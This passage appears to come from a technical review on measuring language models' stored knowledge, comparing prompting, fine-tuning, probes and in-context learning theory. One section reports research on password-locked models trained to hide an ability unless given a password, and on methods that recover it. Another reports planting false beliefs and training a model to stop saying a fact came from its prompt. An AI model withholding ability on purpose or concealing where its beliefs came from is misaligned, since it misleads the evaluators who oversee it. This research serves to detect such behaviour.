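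Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how quickly a model learned individual facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a fact as latent if at least one was right. The model's most likely answer was right for only 2.8% of the terms.

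The model took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn facts it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn the others. Latent facts it had got right in at least a tenth of the samples took an average of 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for the remaining latent facts. Some of the difference between latent and other facts could arise because common terms are both better known and easier to learn. After allowing for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature, the model was still about 2.7 times as likely to learn a latent fact as any other fact in a given pass.

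Learning speed is a poor guide to whether the model already knew a particular fact, even though the averages are far apart. The model learned 69.7% of the facts for which it had shown no latent knowledge, and it learned them fastest around the fourth pass, at nearly 10% per pass. The published averages imply that only about 60 of the 800 facts were latent. In the fourth pass, then, the model learned about 70 facts that it had shown no sign of knowing, which is more than the total number of latent facts. An evaluator who took quick learning as proof of stored knowledge would be wrong most of the time. Some of the 70 may have been latent, since an answer that the model gives with a probability of 1% will be missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time.

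Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 codes for genetics terms and tested it on separate ones, as in the experiments on unlearning. Of 379 held-out codes that the model had got wrong, 22 (5.8%) became right at some point during training. Nearly all of these were among the 40 or so for which it had latent knowledge. This is good evidence of elicitation, because a model is very unlikely to guess a seven-digit code. Of 43 codes that the model had got right at the start, 24 became wrong at some point during training, and this was much more common among codes it wasn't training on. The only training setting they varied was the number of passes, so the speeds they measured may not carry over to other experiments.

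### Equal scores and different responses to training

Both EDL and relearning speed assume that a model's response to training contains information that its current score doesn't. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, argue this in general terms. Suppose two models have the same scores, but the same training would raise one by 10 points and the other by 2. A prediction based on the scores alone would be the same for both models, so it would be off by at least 4 points for one of them.

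Their remedy is to give copies of a model four short, standard courses of training, record how each one changes its scores in five areas, and use these changes to predict how the model will respond to other training. They fixed their method and predictions before looking at the results for GLM-4-9B, a model from a family they hadn't used to develop the method. The predictions had a mean squared error 72–78% lower than predictions from current scores alone, depending on how the measurements were combined. On a second new model, Granite-3.1-8B, the typical error fell from 1.17 to about 0.55 on their standardised scale. The method can still be badly wrong on a particular subject. For GLM's response to science training, one version consistently predicted a change in the wrong direction.

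These results support testing models by training them, but they also reveal a weakness in using a model's response to training to measure stored knowledge. Low EDL and fast relearning on chemistry could mean that the model already knows the chemistry, or that it learns most things quickly. To tell which, the evaluator can train the same model on material of similar difficulty that it can't have seen, such as an invented set of codes, and check whether it learns the chemistry faster.

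## Checking the methods on models whose knowledge is known

An evaluator can't check whether a method has correctly measured an ordinary model's knowledge, because nobody has a list of what the model stored. Experimenters can get around this by building or altering a model themselves. They can put invented facts into its training text, or train it to hide an ability, and then see whether a method misses any of this or reports things the model was never taught. Failure on such a model is stronger evidence than success, because a method that succeeds may still fail on commercial models, which have learned from far messier text.

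### Facts that a model can recite but not answer questions about

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. All are random except the work city, which is where the employer is headquartered. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. In the simplest version, the training data contains one six-sentence biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order.

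They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Deeb and Roger split their invented birthdays in much the same way, but in this experiment nobody had tried to remove any facts from the model, so a good method should find all of them.

By the end of pretraining, the model could recite the biographies. Given the text up to the start of a fact, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it answered nearly every question about the people it had practised on, but only 9.7% of the questions about the others. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, and averaged about 5% on the other five kinds of fact, where guessing would get about 3%. Accuracy changed little with a model of 682 million parameters, 1,350 passes through the biographies and a wide range of fine-tuning settings.

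To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to predict the employer from the model's hidden state at different points in a biography. Its accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, university and major works for Meta, without connecting Meta to Anya's name. A question contains only the name, so the model lacks the cues it needs. It did better on birth dates because they came straight after the name.

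A prompt could have recovered what fine-tuning missed. Given the first four sentences of Anya's biography and the beginning of the fifth, the model would almost certainly name her employer, Meta. The earlier sentences don't reveal where she works, so the answer must come from the weights. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune a model on some facts and find almost nothing when testing it on others, even though the model has memorised them all. The recovery rate used in tests of unlearning gives some protection, because the original model would fail too, showing that the test couldn't detect the facts even before unlearning.

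More varied biographies made fine-tuning work much better:

| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person, different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, different wording, random orders | 96.6% |

With the most varied text, a probe could read all six facts before the first of them appeared in the biography.

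A model can learn to answer questions about people who each have only one biography in its pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with a general collection of text didn't help, so the varied text had to resemble the biographies. When questions about half of the people were mixed into the pretraining text, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography each.

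Models trained on internet text have read well-known facts in many wordings, along with plenty of questions and answers, so they should rarely fail this badly. The risk is greater for a fact that appears in only one document, or in many copies of the same one. With models trained to fill in blanks, like BERT, fine-tuning could extract a fact only if the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a month, day and year. The LAMA benchmark wouldn't have shown this, because all its answers are single tokens.

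### Learning a new way to reach stored facts

A model may also store facts well but be unable to produce them in the test's format. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, using lists that contain no questions, like those Wu and colleagues used. After "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon", the model has to work out that the list gives each landmark's country, then recall Greece.

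Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained two-layer models on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Every statement consisted of a subject, a string of filler tokens and an attribute. The pattern of the filler showed what type of attribute came next, much as "is in" suggests a place. After pretraining, the model could complete these statements, but its accuracy on lists without filler was close to zero. After fine-tuning on lists covering half of the subjects, it could also complete lists covering the other half.

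That training used the same format as the test. Another version left one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, too few to identify the type reliably. The model still learned to complete lists with no filler, and needed about as many subjects as before. The fine-tuning data didn't include the held-out subjects, so it couldn't have taught the model their attributes.

For a simpler version of the task, Vasudeva and colleagues worked out how a one-layer model could do this with two attention heads. The subject head rules out attributes that don't belong to the subject, and the relation head favours attributes of the right type. Together they give each possible attribute $u$ the score

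$$\text{score}(u) = \mathbb{1}[u \text{ has the right type}] + \mathbb{1}[u \text{ belongs to the subject}] - 1$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. For the Parthenon in a list of countries, Greece scores 1. Italy scores 0 because it belongs to another subject, and the year the Parthenon was built scores 0 because it isn't a country. The year the Colosseum was built scores −1.

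Before fine-tuning, the relation head gets the type from the wording of the statement. Fine-tuning teaches it to use the attributes already in the list instead. The subject head stores which attributes belong to which subject, and those links don't have to change. Trained models mostly behaved as this account predicts, although a different random start can produce a different mechanism. Elicitation has a precise meaning in this small case, because fine-tuning changes how the model looks up a fact without adding any of the facts it needs for the held-out subjects.

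The method worked less well when the fine-tuning lists left out some of the possible attributes, because the relation head then never learned their type. With only 32 or 64 subjects for fine-tuning, one-layer models that had learned 2,048 subjects did worse on held-out subjects than models that had learned 256, although both had perfect recall in the original format. A small fine-tuning set may therefore miss a larger share of the facts in a model that has stored more.

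The way the model stored the facts probably explains why fine-tuning worked here but failed on the single biographies. In this pretraining text, every attribute follows its subject's name, in random order and with new filler each time, so the model learns to connect each attribute directly to the name. With the single biographies, the model tied most facts to the sentences before them, and fine-tuning could not change that.

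### Models trained to withhold an ability

Other experimenters take a model that already has an ability and train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the model's ability with the password, then try each method without it to see how much of that performance returns. If the model scores higher with a method than it did with the password, the method is probably teaching it something new.

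Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs. They tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind designed to resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering didn't. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the more resistant kind. Their results also suggest that combining methods helps, though they recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

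The difference between the tasks may come from how much the model has to write. A multiple-choice answer can be one letter, while a working program requires the model to keep performing well over many tokens, and a prompt may not be enough to make it do that. An evaluator who used only prompts on the coding task would have badly underestimated the model.

The recommendation suits withheld abilities better than stored facts. A password-locked model uses its ability without difficulty when given the password, so fine-tuning only has to change when the model uses it. The models trained on single biographies had no such ability to unlock. Fine-tuning can also hide facts by accident, as it did in the KEEN experiments, and a method that removes a deliberate lock won't necessarily recover those facts. When a model's history is unknown, the evaluator also has no password score to help her judge whether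 fine-tuning is recovering what the model knew or teaching it something new.

### The same information in the prompt or in the training data

These trials test how well a method brings out information already in the weights. Another kind of trial gives a model new information, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and compares what the model can do with it in each case. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

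The datasets had to contain information the model couldn't already have. The largest consists of real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with the nouns, adjectives and verbs replaced by invented words of four or five letters, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". Other datasets used nonsense words or fictional celebrities. On the reversal and syllogism datasets, the model scored near chance before it saw the information, which suggests that the answers weren't in its pretraining and that it couldn't guess them from the wording.

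Lampinen and colleagues tested one version of a model with the training text in its prompt and another fine-tuned on that text. They scored each version by the probabilities it gave to several possible answers, without showing the answers in the prompt.

| Dataset | Training text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples linking names and descriptions | give the name from the description, after seeing only name first | prompt near the maximum, fine-tuning near zero |
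| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | reverse the comparison | prompt better, by less |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | draw the conclusion | fine-tuning above chance, prompt much better |
| Nonsense categories | 2,200 short articles | reversals, deductions and little-described categories | prompt moderately better overall |

In the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four names, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of its training examples, whatever the description. An evaluator who asked only for names would conclude that it knew less than a model that had never seen the data.

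Prompting did better overall, even though the comparison was slightly unfair to it. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a randomly chosen eighth of the documents, because long prompts made the model perform worse. Many facts appeared in several documents, so the share of facts left out was smaller than the share of documents left out.

But prompting wasn't always much better. For some categories, the training text stated only which larger category they belonged to, and the test questions were about what followed from that. These questions were hard for both versions, and prompting helped very little. Fine-tuning alone also did better than chance on reversals in the category dataset. A model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may use both facts to infer that eagles are birds, so related facts can make up for a missing reversal.

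On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also greatly reduced the benefit of prompting. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test models from other developers or newer reasoning models.

They then used prompting to generate more training data. A model rephrased and reversed each sentence. It also read the full training set in its prompt and wrote conclusions that linked one document to the rest. Adding these texts brought the fine-tuned model's score on the celebrity reversals close to that of the prompted model. On the category dataset, the fine-tuned model often did better than the prompted one. If the added statements were correct, the original text already implied them, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the model unable to use much of that information.

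So a wrong answer to a reversed question is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. An evaluator could add inferences of this kind to the fine-tuning set to help a model use what it knows, but she would have to check that they don't mention the held-out facts. If a different model writes the inferences, they may include facts from that model's own knowledge and reveal some of the answers.

### Supplying the fact being tested

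*Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) measures whether a model knows a fact by giving it that fact and checking how much its predictions change. If the model already knows who Barack Obama is married to, its predictions should hardly change. The evaluator can either put the fact in the prompt, immediately before the sentence to complete, or fine-tune the model on it.

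Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the missing word before it gets the fact, and $Q$ its probabilities afterwards. One measure is the change in entropy, or uncertainty, and the other is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$\Delta H = H(P) - H(Q), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Suppose a model is 98% sure that the WHO was founded in 1946 and gives 1% each to 1948 and 1949. After being told the correct year, 1948, it gives that year 98% and the other two 1% each. Its entropy is about 0.16 bits both before and after, so the change in entropy is zero and the model appears to have already known the answer. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 6.4 bits, which correctly shows that the fact was new to the model.

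To check these measures, Pezeshkpour took facts that BERT and T5 seemed to lack and created differences in knowledge by fine-tuning the models on sentences with more and more words missing, from "John is married to Niki" down to just "William Sophia". A good measure should then show that the model knows more about John's marriage than William's. KL divergence ranked 74.5% of such pairs correctly for BERT and 67.8% for T5, and the change in entropy did almost as well. Measures based on the rank of the right answer ranked 51.6% and 30.9% correctly.

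But this assumes that a fuller sentence teaches the model more about the marriage. The test used full sentences, so a model fine-tuned on fuller sentences had also been trained on wording closer to the test's. Some of the measured difference may have come from familiarity with that wording.

Putting the fact in the prompt and fine-tuning on it gave strongly correlated results, especially for T5. Most of the mismatches involved places or languages, such as capitals and official languages, and Pezeshkpour concludes that prompting can't replace fine-tuning for these facts. In later tests on InstructGPT and FLAN-T5, the right answer sometimes wasn't among the model's top five answers even when it was in the prompt. About 80% of those failures also involved places or languages.

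Tighidet and colleagues found that models tend to copy from the prompt, so when the fact is in the prompt, this method may add little to reading the probabilities directly. If a model copies perfectly, $Q$ depends only on the answer in the prompt. The KL divergence then depends only on that answer and $P$, and the evaluator could have measured $P$ without supplying the fact.

### How closely planted facts resemble ordinary ones

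Trials like these are useful only if planted knowledge behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, usually one at a time. They put each fact in the prompt, edited specific weights, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

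One false fact that Slocum and colleagues gave a model was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, they asked for things like code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on documents both worked well on such tasks, though less well on practical tasks when the fact was very implausible. Editing the weights worked poorly.

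Models prompted with a false fact often abandoned it when challenged, while models trained on documents asserting it usually kept it. In these challenges, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense, and another model argued against the fact over four turns. When tested with linear probes, facts from documents also often looked like genuine knowledge inside the model, whereas facts from prompts didn't.

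Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the main exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A planted fact is therefore a reasonable substitute for an ordinary one if it is plausible and the model has learned it from varied documents. Slocum and colleagues also found that variety was a major reason training on documents generalised better than training on paraphrases, which agrees with the results on biographies. They didn't test unlearning, so it's unclear whether planting the invented birthdays this way would have made them as hard to remove as facts from pretraining.

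*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined prompting and training. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, and then put a new fact there. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, it used a new fact without mentioning the source only 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 other facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

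An ordinary model's account of where it got an answer is a useful clue, but training can remove that clue. When challenged, the model still held to facts it had learned through separate training more firmly than to facts in the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that those scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on much the same thing they were measuring. As a separate check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's middle layers. These words appeared often when the original model read a false fact, but not when the trained model did.

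Training on one false fact at a time had the side effect of weakening the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, even though its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Planting facts may therefore have changed how readily the model answers questions about invented organisations. An evaluator who uses such questions as a control to estimate guessing should ask them of both the original model and the one with the planted facts.

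### When prompting and fine-tuning disagree

An evaluator who has tried both prompting and fine-tuning on the same held-out facts can compare the results to decide what to check next.

| Prompting | Fine-tuning | If the model holds the fact | If it doesn't | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | both methods reach it | both rely on common answers or hints in names | run both on a control model |
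| right | wrong | the model needs text like the original, or fine-tuning disrupted its recall | the prompt gives the answer away | remove hints from the prompt, and try gentler fine-tuning |
| wrong | right | the prompt is unclear, or the model withholds the answer | the training facts help it guess | give a control model the same fine-tuning |
| wrong | wrong | it recalls the fact only in another direction or context | there is nothing to find | reverse the question, and supply the original text up to the answer |

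The researcher has to compare the results fact by fact, because two methods can get the same total while being right about different facts. Suppose each method gets 60 out of 100 facts right. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 36 facts. An overlap of 55 would suggest that they detect the same information, or that the same answers are easy to guess under both methods. The control model helps distinguish between these two explanations.

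Some disagreement between prompting and fine-tuning is noise, since reordering the demonstrations or the training examples will change some answers. A researcher should repeat each method a few times and count how many answers change between runs. If two fine-tuning runs differ on 12 facts out of 100, and two prompts also differ on 12, then a difference of 15 between prompting and fine-tuning needs no special explanation.

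## Whether the two contributions can be separated in principle

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning makes sense only if the two are different. Some researchers argue that in-context learning is a kind of training that happens as the model reads the prompt. If they are right, a test that leaves the weights unchanged may have more in common with fine-tuning than it seems to.

Whether the two contributions can be separated depends on what an evaluator wants. She might look for different mechanisms inside the model, one that uses the prompt and one that uses stored information. She might try to divide a score between its causes. Or she might only want a limit on how much her procedure supplied. The limit is the easiest of these to get, and it is enough for measuring parametric knowledge.

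### Gradient descent while reading a prompt

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The training software works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can get the same result as gradient descent from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed.

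Their task was linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of numbers or vectors, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. Imagine a separate linear model, $y = Wx$, that starts with $W = 0$. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with $N$ examples and learning rate $\eta$, it predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i^T x_{\text{test}})$$

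An attention layer computes a very similar weighted sum. It compares the current token's query vector with each other token's key vector, then adds up the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Before adding, ordinary attention applies a function called softmax to the weights, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention skips that step. If a linear attention layer uses $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query, and multiplies the total by $\eta/N$, it gives the same prediction as the gradient step.

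Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the model must predict what goes with 3. With a learning rate of 0.4, the gradient step moves $W$ from 0 to 2, so the linear model predicts 6. The attention layer adds 2 × (1 × 3) and 4 × (2 × 3) to get 30, then multiplies by 0.4/2, so it also predicts 6 without computing $W$.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on random regression problems, the layers made the same predictions as gradient descent. Their weights also matched the construction, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one gradient step on such data. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave a more elaborate construction in which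 several layers together perform one step. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find the weights this construction requires. They also expect their own results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Why pretrained models may work differently

These results show that some transformers can do gradient descent in context. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this is much weaker than the claim that language models do it. The models in the regression experiments trained only on sequences of examples from the family of tasks used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text. At LLaMA's dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built construction would also set more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices to zero, whereas the real matrices have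 far fewer values near zero.

Shen and colleagues also argue from the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but a prompted model's answers change when the demonstrations are reordered. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, but Shen and colleagues tried eight demonstrations in ten different orders and found that LLaMA-7B's predictions still varied more with prompting than with this kind of training.

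They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning directly on four classification datasets. They either put up to eight demonstrations in LLaMA-7B's prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes and asked the question without them. Prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36–49%, and it took 512 examples to reach 65–75%. The ten most probable next tokens also overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders.

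The overlap result is weaker evidence against the gradient descent account than it seems, because models fine-tuned with different settings mostly overlapped little with one another too. The fine-tuning also made 200 passes through eight examples, far more than the one or few steps in the constructions. Still, nobody in this debate has shown that a model trained on ordinary text learns from demonstrations by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues call this an open hypothesis and accept that the version they tested, which covers every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong.

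*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) applied actual gradient descent to current models as they read a document. This lowered loss on the document by 5–20% in models with ordinary attention, but by less than 1% in models that include linear attention. The paper attributes the smaller gain to their internal state already doing the same job, which fits von Oswald and colleagues' account, at least for linear attention. But the models retrieved nothing from the updated weights on eight tests of long-context recall and knowledge. When the researchers tried to write facts into the weights with the same training objective, the model learned the format and its reasoning broke down. So even if reading a prompt resembles gradient descent in some ways, a few gradient steps on a text are a poor substitute for having the text in the prompt.

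### A weight change that would have the same effect as the prompt

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) make an exact claim that doesn't depend on linear attention or regression. In each block of a transformer, the attention layer passes its output to a small feedforward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix, $W$. Let the attention layer's output for the current token be $a$ without a prompt and $a + d$ with one, where $d$ is the shift caused by the prompt. With the prompt, the multiplication gives $W(a + d)$.

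To get this result from $a$ alone, someone would have to add a matrix $M$ to $W$ such that $(W + M)a = W(a + d)$, which means that $Ma = Wd$. One solution is $M = W d a^T / |a|^2$, because $a^T a$ is the same as $|a|^2$:

$$\left( W + \frac{W d \, a^T}{|a|^2} \right) a = Wa + Wd \, \frac{a^T a}{|a|^2} = W(a + d)$$

This works whenever $a$ isn't zero. For example, let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$. Then

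$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the prompt, the original matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 1), and without the prompt, the altered matrix maps (1, 0) to the same output.

Suppose the evaluator asks a second question, for which $a$ is (0, 1), and the prompt again adds (0, 1), giving (0, 2). With the $M$ worked out for the first question, the result is (0, 1), the same as without the prompt, because $M$ adds nothing to vectors perpendicular to the original $a$. The second question therefore needs a different $M$. A single matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) would handle both questions, but for a third question with $a = (1, 1)$ it would add (0, 2) where the prompt adds (0, 1).

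In a real model, the shift also varies with the question. Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed change to the weights is likely to reproduce a prompt's effect exactly. But in a one-layer model trained on regression, they fitted a fixed change to as many as 100 queries, and it came close to the prompt's effect on new queries too. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found no general way to reproduce a prompt's effect exactly by changing the existing weights of a linear attention layer, but could do it by adding bias terms to the layer.

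Fine-tuning changes $W$, which affects every later question. With a prompt, the model never computes $M$, and $W$ stays the same throughout. If the evaluator deletes the prompt, $d$ and $M$ are both zero, and the model answers her next question, in a new session, with its original weights.

### What the identity means for measuring knowledge

Later work has mostly extended the identity to more realistic models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended it to other positions in the text and later blocks, but left the analysis of language models to future work. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved versions for the designs used in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and ran tests on small Gemma 3 models. Without the prompt, the model with altered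 parameters produced nearly the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt. But they had to recalculate the parameter changes for every new token, which required first running the original model with the prompt.

The identity follows from algebra alone and holds even for a network with random weights and a prompt of gibberish, so it is not evidence that the model learned anything from the prompt. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes caused by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their evidence of learning comes from an experiment on linear regression, in which the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. The model had trained on regression, so the experiment has the limits Shen and colleagues describe.

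An evaluator can't simply use the size of $M$ to measure how much the prompt supplied, because $M$ isn't unique. In the 2×2 example, any matrix whose first column is (0, 1) would work, whatever is in the second column. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest solution, which is convenient but arbitrary. In theory, as Goldwaser and colleagues point out, one could put the prompt's whole effect into the final layer, so the position of the change doesn't show where the model keeps the information.

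The shift $d$ may also include knowledge that was already in the weights. Suppose a prompt mentions UNESCO without giving its founding date, and the model's early layers retrieve that date, 1945, from the weights. Attention can then carry the date to the question about the WHO, which would make it part of $d$, and so of $M$.

The distinction between prompt and weights becomes harder to draw if someone permanently writes a prompt's effect into the weights. At least two recent methods do this, according to *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026). If a developer used one before handing over a model, whatever it added would count as parametric knowledge even though it began as a prompt, but if the evaluator used one during her test, whatever it added would count as part of what the test supplied.

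### Tests in which only one source can help

The cleanest way to separate the two abilities is to give a model tasks that it can solve with only one of them. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) did this with small transformers trained from scratch on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight drawings labelled with numbers, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In many sequences the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there instead.

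After training, they gave the model two kinds of test:

| Test | Characters | Where the model can find the label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | new ones, labelled 0 or 1 at random in each sequence | only in the context | 1/2 |
| In-weights learning | ones from training, with their usual labels, and the last one absent from the context | only in the weights | usually 1/1,600 |

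At first, no model was good at both using the context and remembering labels. Repeating characters more often within sequences, or raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, made the models better at using the context but worse at remembering labels. The models managed both when character frequencies were about as skewed as word frequencies in natural language. Even then, they remembered labels only for common characters, and their recall for rare ones stayed at chance.

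In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. In-context learning appeared, then faded as the models came to rely on memorised labels, although copying from the context would have solved every training sequence. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal that in-context learning was fading. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the fading.

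Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain this with a simplified model that makes one prediction from memory and one from the context, then uses whichever it estimates to be more accurate for that input. Memory is unreliable for a character the model has seen only twice, so the model uses the context. After thousands of appearances, memory may be more accurate than a context that also contains irrelevant labels. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small commercial language model, to memorise certain data, and its in-context learning got worse. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on facts may therefore also reduce its ability to learn from demonstrations.

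Having a clean test for each contribution doesn't imply that each has a separate mechanism. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning in a two-layer model relies on the context as well as memory. The model had memorized which label went with a character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context, though it could be beside the wrong character. The model chose correctly between the two available labels 98.7% of the time when the right label was in the context, but did barely better than chance when it wasn't. This strategy used the same second-layer attention heads that had carried out in-context learning earlier in training, while the first layer changed its role.

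If a language model stored some facts this way, it would answer an open question about them incorrectly but a multiple-choice question correctly. Neither the weights alone nor the listed options alone could explain the correct answer.

These tests are hard to reproduce on a model trained on the web. Chan, Santoro and colleagues knew every sequence their models had been trained on, so they could be sure that a character was new or that its label was available only from training. Someone evaluating a commercial model usually can't be sure that a fact was absent from its training data. The Omniglot labels were also arbitrary numbers unrelated to the drawings, whereas the labels in most prompts have familiar meanings and the names in factual questions often hint at the answers. Planting invented facts avoids some of these problems, but only for those facts.

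### Why a score doesn't divide into shares

An evaluator could leave mechanisms aside and ask how much of a score comes from the demonstrations and how much from fine-tuning. Suppose she tests a model on 100 questions in four conditions, with these invented results:

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 60% | 62% |

The demonstrations and fine-tuning together add 42 points. Counting the demonstrations first attributes 30 points to them and 12 to fine-tuning. Counting fine-tuning first attributes 40 points to it and 2 to the demonstrations. Both calculations are correct, and the scores give no reason to prefer either one.

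The gains overlap because both procedures can fix some of the same errors, such as answers in the wrong format. If adding a procedure never turns a right answer into a wrong one, there must be at least 48 questions that the model gets right with either procedure alone, since 50 + 60 − 62 = 48. It got 20 of those right with neither procedure, so there are at least 28 wrong answers that either one alone can fix. When the evaluator uses both, it makes no sense to ask which one was responsible for fixing those answers.

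She could average over the two orders, which gives 16 points to the demonstrations and 26 to fine-tuning. This is the Shapley value, a convention from game theory for sharing credit. But she couldn't use the 16 to predict what would happen if she removed the demonstrations. She would lose 30 points if the model weren't fine-tuned and 2 if it were.

Changing the scale doesn't help here either. Demonstrations improve the original model's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4, and fine-tuning improves them to 3:2, a factor of 6. If the effects were independent on this scale, both together would give odds of 6:1, or about 86%, instead of 62%.

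In other cases, neither source is much use without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues' final model, for example, needed both the memorised pairing and the label in the context. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) builds this dependence into its task. The weights store how likely one symbol is to follow another, and the model must infer from the prompt how much each earlier symbol matters, so assigning each source a share of the result would mean little. The paper suggests that language models may combine stored word patterns with the prompt in a similar way.

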